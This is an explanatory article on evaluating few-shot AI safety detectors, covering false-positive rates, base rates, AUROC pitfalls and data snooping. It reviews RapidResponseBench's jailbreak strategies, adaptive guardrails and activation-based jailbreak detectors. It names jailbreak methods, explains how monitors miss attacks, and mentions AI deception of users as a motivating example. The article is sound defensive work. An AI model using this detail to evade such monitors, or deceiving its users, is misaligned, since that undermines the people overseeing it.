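# How to report few-shot safety detectors: false-positive rates, baselines and limitations

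## Few-shot detectors and the numbers that describe them

A few-shot safety detector is a classifier that learns to flag unwanted behaviour by an AI system, or misuse of it, from a small number of real examples, called shots. It might flag jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to produce what it was trained to refuse), deceptive answers, or an AI agent following a stranger's instructions. Some detectors are language models with the examples in their prompts. Others are small statistical classifiers trained on numerical summaries of the text, or probes, which are small, usually linear classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input.

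Few-shot detectors are useful because a new kind of attack can do its damage before developers have collected the many labelled cases that a conventional classifier needs. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) note in *Rapid Response* that attackers have publicly broken even state-of-the-art jailbreak defences within hours of release. They propose that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block a whole class of them after seeing a handful, rather than count on a perfect defence. Rare failures can also leave developers short of examples, even without an attacker. If a model deceives its users once in a million conversations, nobody has a large collection of genuine deceptions to train on.

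Few-shot detectors are attractive when examples are scarce, but the same scarcity makes them hard to evaluate. Few examples for training often means few for testing, and a detector can score very well on a test that looks nothing like the traffic it will process in use.

### From a score to a decision

A detector gives each exchange, such as a prompt and its reply, a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicion. It flags any exchange that scores above a chosen threshold. The system may then block the flagged exchange or pass it to a human reviewer or a slower, more thorough classifier, and this choice is separate from the choice of threshold.

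Suppose a detector has scored 1,200 test exchanges, of which 200 are attacks and 1,000 are benign. The table below groups them into score bands. The last four columns of each row show the results of setting the threshold at the bottom of that row's band.

| Score | Attacks | Benign | TPR | FPR | Precision | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 120 | 10 | 60% | 1% | 92.3% | 10.8% |
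| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40 | 40 | 80% | 5% | 76.2% | 17.5% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 150 | 90% | 20% | 47.4% | 31.7% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 10 | 300 | 95% | 50% | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 10 | 500 | 100% | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the detector flags 120 of the 200 attacks, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 60%. The TPR is also called recall, sensitivity or the detection rate. The detector also flags 10 of the 1,000 benign exchanges, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%. An operating point is a threshold together with the TPR and FPR it produces. In total, the detector flags 130 of the 1,200 exchanges, a flag rate of 10.8%. Its precision is 92.3%, because 120 of those 130 exchanges are attacks. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 flags another 40 attacks and another 40 benign exchanges.

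These measures have different denominators. TPR is the share of attacks that are flagged and FPR is the share of benign cases that are flagged, so neither depends on the ratio of attacks to benign cases. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are attacks, so it falls as the proportion of benign cases rises. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) show this with 20 cases in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. A classifier with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% has a precision of 0.6 on ten positives and ten negatives, but 0.33 on five positives and fifteen negatives. Its accuracy, the share of all its decisions that are right, is 0.6 both times and so doesn't reveal the drop in precision.

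The remaining measure, AUROC, needs no chosen threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of medical testing, interprets this area in two ways: as the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one, and as the average TPR over all possible FPRs. The table's 200 attacks and 1,000 benign exchanges make 200,000 pairs. If each pair within the same band counts as half, the attack scores higher in 184,700 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.5 for random scoring.

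In practice the usual way to choose a threshold is to decide how many false alarms the operator can bear and work backwards. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule out for jailbreak detectors. Let *C* be a set of benign calibration examples, *s*(*x*) the detector's score for example *x*, and α the target FPR. The threshold is then

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of { *s*(*x*) : *x* in *C* }

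and the detector flags anything that scores above τ. For a target of 1% and 200 calibration examples, this puts the threshold just below the two highest benign scores. Two odd prompts therefore settle the matter, and two different odd prompts would have settled it elsewhere. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values (2021)* gives the exact distribution of the FPR that a threshold of this kind really delivers, on the assumption that future benign traffic resembles the calibration set. With 200 examples and a 1% target, it works out at anything from about 0.1% to 2.7% in nineteen cases out of twenty.

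One can also fix the TPR and accept the resulting FPR. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, set their main threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. This suits comparisons between detectors. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers will generally want to use the benign quantile instead, because benign traffic takes up most of the reviewers' time.

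### When attacks are rare

In the invented test above, one exchange in six was an attack. Real test sets also contain a large share of attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or misbehaving AI agents in recordings of what the agents did. In the test sets that included both normal and bad cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share. Live traffic, by contrast, consists overwhelmingly of ordinary requests, such as help with an email.

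So take 1,000,000 exchanges of which 100 are attacks, a base rate of 0.01%, and a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. It flags 90 of the attacks. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 exchanges, which is about 10,000. Its precision is 90 out of roughly 10,090, or 0.9%, and a reviewer will open some 110 innocent exchanges for every attack. If the developers bring the FPR down to 0.05%, the detector flags about 500 benign exchanges instead and precision rises to about 15%. In general, for a base rate π,

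precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The next table applies the formula to the same million exchanges.

| FPR | Benign exchanges flagged | Precision at 90% TPR | Precision at 100% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47.4% | 50.0% |

Within a row, a detector that never misses an attack is barely more precise than one that misses a tenth of them. Precision changes by a factor of 500 down a column. For half of all flags to be right, the FPR has to be about as small as the base rate.

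Researchers in computer security faced this problem long before those working on language models. In 2000 Axelsson published *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is to ignore the base rate when judging a test. If a medical test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson applied the same reasoning to a hypothetical small installation with 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, precision would drop to around 2%, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits what an intrusion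 detector can do.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but Axelsson's claim about people is less certain. He thought operators would stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false. His evidence came from power stations, ships and paper mills, and he said nobody had run the experiment for intrusion detection. The precision a detector needs also depends on what happens after a flag. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes (2026)* gives the example of telephone fraud, where more false alarms can be justified if a flag prompts a callback before a large transfer than if it blocks a routine call. A precision of 1% would be intolerable if each flag suspended an account, but it might be acceptable if each flag only sent the exchange to a second classifier.

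A large developer can achieve an FPR of about 0.05%. *Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026)* reports that a two-stage system, run on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, would have refused 0.05% of queries. This is strictly a flag rate, because it includes correct refusals as well as mistaken ones, but the two rates are nearly equal when attacks are rare. Research papers often use much looser limits. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) observe that misuse is far more common in benchmarks built to study it than in the real world. They therefore reject the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that changes with the share of attacks, and report recall at a fixed limit on the FPR. This is the right way to report a result, but their limit is 10%. The first row of the table shows the effect of running a detector at that FPR when one exchange in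 10,000 is an attack.

A false-positive rate (FPR) such as "1%" means little unless the paper names the unit, because an FPR per message and an FPR per conversation are different quantities. Many monitors check an agent's work step by step and flag the whole session if any step looks bad. If each step of a benign session has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the chances are independent, a session of twenty steps has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

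Since nobody knows the true base rate, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. In its example of 100,000 interactions, a defence stops 90% of attacks and lets through 99% of benign calls. Precision is 47.6% if one interaction in a hundred is an attack, and by the formula above it is 8.3% if one in a thousand is. The formula also assumes that benign traffic gets similar scores in use and in the test. Abbasi and colleagues held the base rate at 2% and varied only the share of deliberately difficult cases in the benign traffic. The precision of one detector ranged from 0.039 to 0.117.

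### How a high AUROC can hide a useless detector

That same detector had an AUROC of 0.879, which most readers would consider respectable. At a 2% attack rate and the threshold fixed in training, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Part of the gap again comes from the base rate, which doesn't affect AUROC. The rest arises because AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, while this precision was measured at only one.

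A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still catch no attacks at an FPR of 1%. For example, a detector might give every attack a score of 0.7 and score 950 of 1,000 benign exchanges below 0.5. The other 50, perhaps long technical questions from security researchers, score between 0.8 and 1.0. Each attack outranks 950 of the 1,000 benign exchanges, so the AUROC is 0.95. But any threshold low enough to catch the attacks also flags the 50 high-scoring benign exchanges, which is an FPR of 5%.

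A second imaginary detector scores 80% of attacks above every benign exchange, while the scores of the remaining 20% fall at random among the benign ones. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.90 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5), but it catches 80% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. Anyone who chose between the two by AUROC would pick the wrong one. Tehabsim and colleagues found real jailbreak detectors that fail in the same way as the first detector.

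Much of the case for looking at the low-FPR end of the curve comes from work on privacy. A membership inference attack is also a detector, since it tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected to scoring such attacks by their average success. In their example, attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on everyone else, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Their average success is the same, but A is a serious breach of privacy and B is worthless. They also tested a standard attack on an image classifier. It was right 60% of the time on a balanced set, comfortably better than chance, but its TPR was zero at an FPR of 0.1%.

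They argue that AUROC, like average accuracy, gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. More than half of the area can come from FPRs above 50%. They recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed and very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and drawing the ROC curve on logarithmic axes so that the low end is visible. The argument also applies to safety detectors, and is if anything stronger there, because a false positive affects a user who did nothing wrong rather than wasting a snooper's time.

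Advice differs on what to report alongside AUROC or in place of it. Saito and Rehmsmeier favour precision-recall plots when one class is rare. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security (2020)*, a catalogue of common errors, also recommends them, but warns that they too can mislead if attacks are more common in the test set than in practice. Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR because these do not depend on the base rate, which is often unknown. This seems the better choice for a safety detector, because readers can easily compute precision for any base rate from the TPR and FPR, but can do very little with only the precision from a test set that is half attacks. AUROC is still useful for comparing how well two detectors rank cases overall. *Dos and Don'ts* suggests measuring only the area under the ROC curve up to the highest FPR the operator could tolerate.

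### Three sets of data and two kinds of test

A few-shot detector uses three sets of examples. Developers build the score from the reference data, which contain the shots, usually some benign examples for contrast, and any synthetic variants of the shots that the developers have generated. They set the threshold with the calibration data, which are benign, and measure the result on the test data. Only the reference and test data need attacks, so a developer who has seen a new jailbreak three times can still calibrate on a hundred thousand ordinary exchanges. With so few attacks, however, the score may depend on incidental features of the three examples, and the TPR can't be estimated well from a few test cases.

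Overlap between the collections can make a detector look better than it is. A detector tends to give low scores to benign prompts that it saw in training. If those prompts are also used for calibration, the threshold will be too low, and the FPR on fresh traffic will exceed its target. Tuning the threshold on the test data also makes results look too good, because it selects the best threshold for those cases, which no operator would know in advance. Such mistakes are common even among careful people. *Dos and Don'ts* reviewed 30 papers from the leading security conferences and found that 73% had at least partly engaged in data snooping, which is the use in development of information that would not be available in practice.

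How much the test attacks differ from the shots also matters for a few-shot detector. They may be new attacks made with the same method (the same attack family), attacks made with a modified version of it, or attacks from a family new to the detector. A high TPR on the first kind is evidence that the detector has learned the attack it was shown, but gives little evidence of how well it detects the other two. A TPR averaged over several families can hide a family that the detector always misses, so Tehabsim and colleagues report each family separately.

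All of this concerns static tests, in which the attacks are not designed around the detector. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the detector behaves and changes the attack in response. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness (2019)*, a checklist for research on defences, advises researchers to specify the attacker they are defending against, assume that this attacker knows how the defence works, and try adaptive attacks against the whole system. Few detector papers do all this. Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, one included adaptive attackers, and their own study did not. Tehabsim and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers either, but they acknowledge this and limit their claims to published jailbreaks.

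An FPR measured on live traffic should hold as long as the traffic stays similar, since ordinary users have no motive to set off false alarms. A TPR from a static test is less likely to hold, because it measures how well the detector catches existing attacks, and people who create new ones have a strong motive to evade it.

### What to ask of a report

A reader with a paper or a company's report on a few-shot detector in hand can get a long way with these questions.

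- How many real examples of the behaviour went into the detector, who chose them, and how many synthetic variants did the developers add?
- On what benign traffic did they measure the FPR, how much of it was there, and does it resemble what the detector will meet in use?
- Is the FPR per message, per conversation or per user?
- Did they fix the threshold before they looked at the test data, and on which examples?
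- At that threshold, what is the TPR for each attack family, including families absent from the shots?
- At a believable base rate, how many flags a day does this come to, what share of them would be right, and what happens to the person behind a wrong one?
- How does a simpler method do with the same examples and the same FPR?
- How far would the figures move with a different handful of shots, or with another test set of the same size?
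- Has anyone who knew how the detector worked tried to get past it?

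## RapidResponseBench: blocking a type of jailbreak after one example

In November 2024 Peng and colleagues introduced RapidResponseBench, a benchmark for defences that learn to block a type of jailbreak from a few examples. It provides a fixed set of attacks, benign prompts and scoring rules, so that researchers can compare defences. The benchmark simulates a developer who has just noticed a new way of jailbreaking a deployed model and must use one or a few successful examples to update a filter before the method spreads. After seeing one example of each method, the best defence they tried cut the success rate of new attacks by the same methods more than 240-fold.

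### Attacks, models and defences

The benchmark covers six published jailbreaking strategies: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, Many-shot Jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. The researchers produced three sets of attacks by applying these strategies to requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Each set uses 100 requests, and no request appears in more than one set. The defences take their examples from the training set. The in-distribution test set uses the same strategies. An altered test set, which the paper calls out-of-distribution, uses a modified version of each strategy, as an attacker might after a defence blocked the original.

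The altered attacks only approximate a real attacker, because the researchers wrote the modifications themselves and ran the same ones against every defence. The researchers acknowledge that attackers who knew how a defence worked might design new strategies to get around it.

The attacks target the language models GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. An input guard, Llama-Guard-2-8B, screens the prompts sent to each model. The guard is a language model trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeds only if the guard lets it through and the target model then gives a harmful answer, as judged by another classifier built on Llama-3-70B. The attack success rate (ASR) therefore measures the whole system and doesn't give the guard's TPR. For example, if a guard misses 4% of attacks and the target model refuses two-thirds of those, the ASR is 1.3%.

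Peng and colleagues compared five ways of updating this system:

- Guard Fine-tuning trains Llama Guard further on attacks and benign prompts.
- Guard Few-shot leaves Llama Guard as it is and puts the five known attacks most similar to the incoming prompt into its context.
- Embedding converts each prompt into a list of numbers with a small language model and fits a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the result.
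- Regex has a language model write text patterns that match the known attacks, and blocks any prompt that matches one.
- Defense Prompt has a language model write a short reminder, which the system adds to the user's prompt before the target model reads it.

The last of these gives no score and relies on the target model to refuse, so it is not a detector. It is still a useful comparison because an operator who wants fewer jailbreaks may not care which component stops them.

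### Results with one example per strategy

With one example per strategy, Guard Fine-tuning reduced the ASR by an average of 99.6% on the in-distribution attacks and 93.6% on the altered ones, compared with the same system using the original Llama Guard. The paper also reports these reductions as more than 240-fold and more than 15-fold.

Regex also did well in distribution, with a reduction of more than 15-fold from one example, but it fell much further behind Guard Fine-tuning on the altered attacks. A pattern fitted to the wording of one version of an attack may not match the next. If the benchmark had included only the in-distribution set, Regex would have looked like a reasonable choice that takes little compute. Embedding also did worse on the altered attacks, while Defense Prompt sometimes did better on them than on the originals.

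The headline figures average over six strategies and three models, but the paper also plots results separately for each strategy and target model. Many-shot Jailbreaking against GPT-4o is missing from these plots because it never succeeded, which left no success rate to reduce.

### What "one example" contained

All five defences learned from more than the single observed example. For each jailbreak strategy, the researchers had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write about 1,000 variants of the observed jailbreak, each in the same style but for a different harmful request, a step they call jailbreak proliferation. Six strategies gave about 6,000 attacks (about 5,000 for GPT-4o). Guard Fine-tuning trained on these and an equal number of benign prompts, so only six of its roughly 12,000 training prompts were observed jailbreaks.

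This is a sensible way to use a scarce example, since variants are easier to produce than new attacks are to find. But "one example" refers to how many attacks a developer has to find, not how much data the detector needs, and the variants account for most of the result. Peng and colleagues varied the number of variants from zero to 1,000 per strategy, with one observed jailbreak for each strategy. The average ASR under Guard Fine-tuning, across both test sets, fell from 12% without variants to about 1.3% with 1,000.

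This comparison is well designed because the run without variants repeated the observed jailbreak until the training set was as large as in the full run. The improvement therefore came from the variety of the attacks rather than from extra training. Regex and Embedding gained less, with their ASRs roughly halving. Defense Prompt hardly improved, although without variants it had beaten both Regex and Guard Fine-tuning, so a developer with no model willing to write jailbreaks might rank the defences differently. The choice of generator mattered less than the number of variants. Moving from the weakest generator (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) cut the ASR under Guard Fine-tuning by about 40%, though not steadily, and had little effect on the other defences.

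Some of the variants were faulty. The paper includes one that keeps the form of a Skeleton Key attack but asks only for a household device that could warn a community of an emergency. It still entered the collection as an attack. Enough such cases could train a guard to block any prompt in that form, including harmless ones, and the ASR would not show this. A report that uses generated examples should give the share that a person checked and found faithful, the number of real examples, the number of variants per example and the model that wrote them.

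The benchmark also starts after the first example has been found. It assumes that the developer can recognise harmful answers by analysing them afterwards, even though the system couldn't do so in time to stop them. Peng and colleagues write that their approach suits misuse in which each failure does little damage and an attacker needs many exchanges, but that rapid response may be inadequate on its own if a single answer could cause serious harm. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has since listed rapid response among the safeguards for its ASL-3 deployment standard, a level of protection it has defined for its own models. The other safeguards include real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report jailbreaks.

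### The refusal rate on WildChat

To measure the effect on ordinary users, Peng and colleagues counted how often the system refused prompts from WildChat, an open collection of queries that people had sent to ChatGPT. Two automatic moderation tools had already removed inappropriate content from the prompts they used. All five defences raised the refusal rate, Guard Fine-tuning the least. The paper describes the increases as acceptable but doesn't define a maximum acceptable increase. For Guard Fine-tuning, it also plots ASR against refusal rate with 1, 5 and 25 examples per strategy, so readers can see the results at other thresholds.

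After fine-tuning, the researchers used the training data to set the guard's threshold so that the system would refuse the same share of prompts as before. A threshold calibrated on training prompts is usually too low for new ones, and the small rise in refusals despite this calibration fits that pattern.

Peng and colleagues also note that Guard Fine-tuning's low refusal rate may come partly from fitting the guard to WildChat, which the original Llama Guard had probably never trained on. The benign training and test prompts both come from WildChat, while the training attacks come from a few scripts and one generator. A guard could therefore separate benign prompts from attacks partly by learning WildChat's usual topics, the length of its prompts and the way people typed to ChatGPT. It would then refuse few WildChat prompts even if it had learned rather little about jailbreaks. That familiarity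 would not help in a coding assistant or a bank's help line, where prompts look different.

Filtering makes the test easier still. Moderation tools remove many prompts that are harmless but sound alarming, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a violent scene from a novel, and a guard is most likely to err on these. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a guard refuses 0.2% of filtered prompts and 20% of the alarming but harmless ones. If the latter make up 2% of a product's benign traffic, the FPR in use is

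0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 0.6%

which is three times the rate on the filtered set. Over a million benign prompts the operator would wrongly refuse about 6,000 instead of 2,000.

A refusal rate also combines errors from the guard and the target model, because either can refuse. For Defense Prompt, the refusal rate is the only way to measure how often it causes wrongful refusals. For the four guards, a report could give the guard's own FPR beside the system's refusal rate, so that readers could see which component to fix.

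The WildChat figure still shows that the updated guard did not achieve its low ASR by refusing everything, which is the first thing to rule out. To estimate the FPR on unseen traffic, the researchers would have needed fresh benign prompts for both calibration and testing. A second source of traffic would show how much the guard relies on recognising WildChat. Innocent prompts that resemble the attacks, such as a puzzle that contains a cipher, would also help.

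### Fold reductions and the attacks that remain

A 240-fold reduction and a 99.6% reduction are the same result to within rounding, though the first sounds far more impressive. A reported 99.6% covers anything from about 222-fold to 286-fold. The fold figure is so sensitive because its denominator is the number of attacks that still succeed, which is close to zero.

The following figures are invented, but their scale matches the benchmark's. Suppose six strategies are each applied to 100 requests, giving 600 attacks, and that 240 of these succeed before the update.

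| Attacks still succeeding | ASR after the update | Percentage reduction | Fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 600 | 0% | 100% | infinite |
| 1 of 600 | 0.17% | 99.6% | 240 |
| 2 of 600 | 0.33% | 99.2% | 120 |
| 3 of 600 | 0.5% | 98.8% | 80 |
| 16 of 600 | 2.7% | 93.3% | 15 |

A second successful attack would halve the 240-fold headline figure but barely change the ASR. Chance alone can easily produce such a difference. A system that lets through three attacks in 600 on average will let through one or none about a fifth of the time. The usual 95% interval for a count of one is about 0.03 to 5.6. With the starting count held fixed, that corresponds to anything from 43-fold to more than 9,000-fold. For a count of 16, the interval is about 9-fold to 26-fold. In this example, the 15-fold result is therefore measured more precisely than the 240-fold result that would lead the abstract.

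The number of attacks that still succeed also depends on how success is judged. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its automated judge, which combines several models, labelled 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as hazardous. It therefore warns against treating absolute rates of unsafe responses as precise, and grades systems against a fixed reference, which offsets some of the error common to all of them. Peng and colleagues used a different judge on different attacks, so these percentages don't apply to their results.

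This is an argument for relative figures, such as a fold reduction, only when both counts are large. When one count is nearly zero, a few wrong verdicts can make up much of it. If the judge in the invented example wrongly counts two failed attacks as successes both before and after the update, 242 attacks appear to succeed before it and three after it, so a true 240-fold reduction looks like an 81-fold one.

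A ratio also omits the starting point. A 240-fold reduction could take an ASR from 48% to 0.2% or from 2.4% to 0.01%, and these leave the operator with very different problems. For Guard Fine-tuning, the 1.3% average ASR over both test sets is more informative. Because the two sets are the same size, the ASR on the altered attacks can't have been above about 2.6%. If attempts were independent, which real ones are not, someone who tried 100 times at 1.3% each would have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once.

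One sentence would fix all this: "240 of 600 attacks succeeded before the update and one of 600 afterwards." Readers can calculate the fold reduction from these counts and see how little data it rests on. The counts for each of the six strategies would fit in a small table.

### How later guardrails count their examples

Two later systems also adapt to new attacks from few examples, though what counts as an example in each differs somewhat from Peng and colleagues' definition. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built *AdaptiveGuard* with Transurban, a toll-road operator that uses a language model to answer customers. The guard is a small model based on GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. A novelty detector flags prompts that look unlike the guard's training data, and the guard then updates itself on the flagged prompts one at a time. Yang and colleagues simulated this with ten jailbreak methods.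 After each update, they tested the guard on 50 held-out attacks that used the same method, and it reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates.

The median of two updates here means two prompts, with no generated variants, but the slowest method took 38 updates. Before these updates, the guard was trained on 19,138 ordinary prompts labelled safe or unsafe, and another 17,176 jailbreak prompts helped it learn to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A reader would want to know how closely those earlier jailbreaks resembled the ten test methods before crediting the result to two examples.

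The other system comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that has used it since April 2026 as the main way to update its commercial guardrail. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six rounds of updates to a guard with 1.7 billion parameters. Three rounds dealt with new jailbreak techniques and three with kinds of harmful content that the guard had not covered. Each round starts with at least 30 examples. Staff collect them from customer reports, internal testing, published research and security forums, or the system finds them by grouping unusual traffic. Other language models then generate about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmful and half benign. The system keeps 50% to 70% of these samples, mainly those that the current guard misclassifies or classifies with low confidence.

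| System | Observed examples of a new attack | Generated from them | Other training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard Fine-tuning (Peng and colleagues) | 1 per strategy | about 1,000 attacks | about 6,000 benign prompts, plus Llama Guard's original training |
| AdaptiveGuard (Yang and colleagues) | median of 2, up to 38 | none | 19,138 ordinary prompts and 17,176 earlier jailbreaks |
| Sangfor's guardrail (Ming and colleagues) | at least 30 | about 4,000 samples, half of them benign | about 200,000 records for the first version |

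By the first column, Sangfor's system needs 30 times as many examples as Guard Fine-tuning. That comparison is not very meaningful, because Sangfor's examples had to define threats that its staff met in practice, while Peng and colleagues generated theirs with scripts that produce one known attack at a time. Sangfor also reports how much human work an update takes, which the number of examples doesn't measure. Staff spend about two hours confirming a threat and preparing the examples, and the update is ready 16 to 24 hours after the start. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

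AdaptiveGuard needs no such confirmation, but it can learn only from what its novelty detector catches. Yang and colleagues drew both the update prompts and the held-out attacks from the 992 jailbreaks, out of 1,050, that the detector had already flagged. This favors the guard, because its detection rate after adapting excludes the other 58, which were presumably among the hardest to notice. When Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's threats, its detector never flagged two kinds of misinformation phrased in ordinary language, so the guard never adapted to them. This is a rival's test, but the explanation is plausible, since a detector of unusual prompts wouldn't be expected to flag ordinary-looking ones.

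### What they report about false positives

Calibrating a threshold on training data can understate the false-positive rate, as AdaptiveGuard's novelty detector shows. Yang and colleagues set its threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on the guard's own training prompts, so it flags 1% of those. They tested it on 954 validation prompts of the familiar kind and the 1,050 jailbreaks, and report a precision of 96.8% and a recall of 95.5%. These figures imply about 33 false alarms among the 954 prompts, or roughly 3.5%. Differences between the training and validation prompts may explain some of the gap.

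The paper reports an F1 score for the adapted guard itself. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and Pramod and colleagues rejected it for misuse monitoring. The median was 85% on the same 954 prompts, of which 314 are safe and 640 unsafe. If unsafe is the positive class, as is usual, guards with very different false-positive rates could get that score. A guard that flagged no safe prompts and caught 74% of the unsafe ones would score 85%, as would one that caught every unsafe prompt and flagged 72% of the safe ones.

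The gap matters because the 50 held-out attacks per method include no benign prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on them. It would also get an F1 of 80.3% on the 954 prompts. Yang and colleagues tried a version of their method that updates all of the guard's parameters, and that guard scored 100% on the attacks, with an F1 of 80.0%. They took the lower F1 as a sign that the guard had forgotten some of its earlier training, but it might equally have begun to flag almost everything. An FPR on the 314 safe prompts would have shown whether it had.

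Sangfor's results include a real case of this. On role-play jailbreaks, the guard had an F1 of 84.1% before the six updates, which looks tolerable. But its TPR was 97.4% and its FPR was 66.9%, so it blocked two-thirds of the benign role-play prompts in the test. After the updates, the FPR was 1.7% and the TPR was 97.7%. On requests that promote or assist gambling, the FPR fell from 17.8% to 1.5% while the TPR rose from 42.6% to 98.9%. Ming and colleagues give these rates in a comparison of ways to select training data, which covers two of the six threats. The results are strong, and the rates are more useful to an operator than the F1 scores in the main table.

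The benign test cases, unlike Peng and colleagues', include traffic that the guard had wrongly flagged. Where there was too little of it, staff wrote near misses to add. An FPR of 1.5% on these cases is more reassuring than the same figure on filtered chat would be. It does not estimate the rate on Sangfor's live traffic, most of which is presumably easier. Some of the sets are also small. The one for dangerous safety advice has 56 benign cases, so a single false alarm moves its FPR by 1.8 percentage points.

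Three more of Sangfor's test sets reproduce published attacks and have no benign cases. Because false positives are impossible on these sets, F1 depends only on recall and is higher than recall unless both are 0% or 100%. The final guard's F1 scores of 94.0%, 97.1% and 92.4% correspond to recall of about 89%, 94% and 86%. The guard therefore misses about 14% of the attacks in the last set, though a casual reader of the table might assume it misses 8%.

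Sangfor also uses F1 to decide whether to deploy an updated guard. The guard must score at least 95% on the new threat, and its score on earlier threats may not drop by more than five points. On the role-play set, a guard that caught every attack could meet the first condition while blocking about 20% of the benign prompts. A limit on the FPR would rule that out directly.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) fixes the FPR first and then reports the TPR with a margin of error, a form of reporting that these papers lack. Its detector is adaptive but not few-shot, since it trains on a month of data and then retrains every week. At an FPR of 1%, the detector caught 98.0% of jailbreaks (plus or minus 2.0 points) when it trained only on the first month, and 99.8% (plus or minus 0.03) when it retrained weekly with correct labels. The TPR was also 99.8% when the system supplied its own labels.

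## Four jailbreak detectors retested at fixed false-positive rates

In *Beyond AUROC*, a November 2026 preprint, Tehabsim and colleagues also fixed the FPR first, but for kinds of detector that other researchers had already published. They set each detector's threshold for an FPR of 5%, then 1%, and counted how many attacks it flagged from each of twelve families. For the detector they studied most closely, their AUROCs were close to the published ones, but at a fixed FPR on real users' prompts it caught far fewer attacks than those AUROCs suggest.

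### How the detectors score a prompt

The four detectors take their input from inside the language model they protect, while it processes the prompt, before it writes a reply. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token (a word or part of one), called the token's hidden state.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes MTK, a detector that compares a prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts, called anchors. At each layer, MTK ranks all 1,600 anchors by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's, and records the rank of the nearest benign anchor. If 30 malicious anchors are closer, its rank is 31. (In practice, MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign anchors.) This gives one number per layer, and an isolation forest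 then scores how unusual the sequence is. The forest, a standard tool, splits data repeatedly at random and gives a high score to any case that a few splits can separate from the rest. It trains only on benign sequences, and the malicious anchors are plain harmful requests, so MTK needs no jailbreak examples.

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) needs only four reference prompts: two unsafe ones and two safe ones, which ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets. It pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect the likelihood of that reply. It then selects the parts of the model where the unsafe prompts give similar gradients and the safe prompts give different ones, and stores the average unsafe gradient for those parts. A new prompt's score is the average cosine similarity between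 its gradient and the stored one, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction.

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looks for early signs of a refusal. It uses a list of words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". At each layer, it converts the hidden state into scores for every word in the model's vocabulary and measures how closely these match the list. It then adds up the matches over the layers that respond most strongly to unsafe prompts, which the researchers identified with six safe and six unsafe examples. They designed the detector for models that accept images as well as text, and four of the six examples in each set include an image.

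The linear probe is the simplest of the four. Its score is a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights fitted to separate benign reference prompts from malicious ones.

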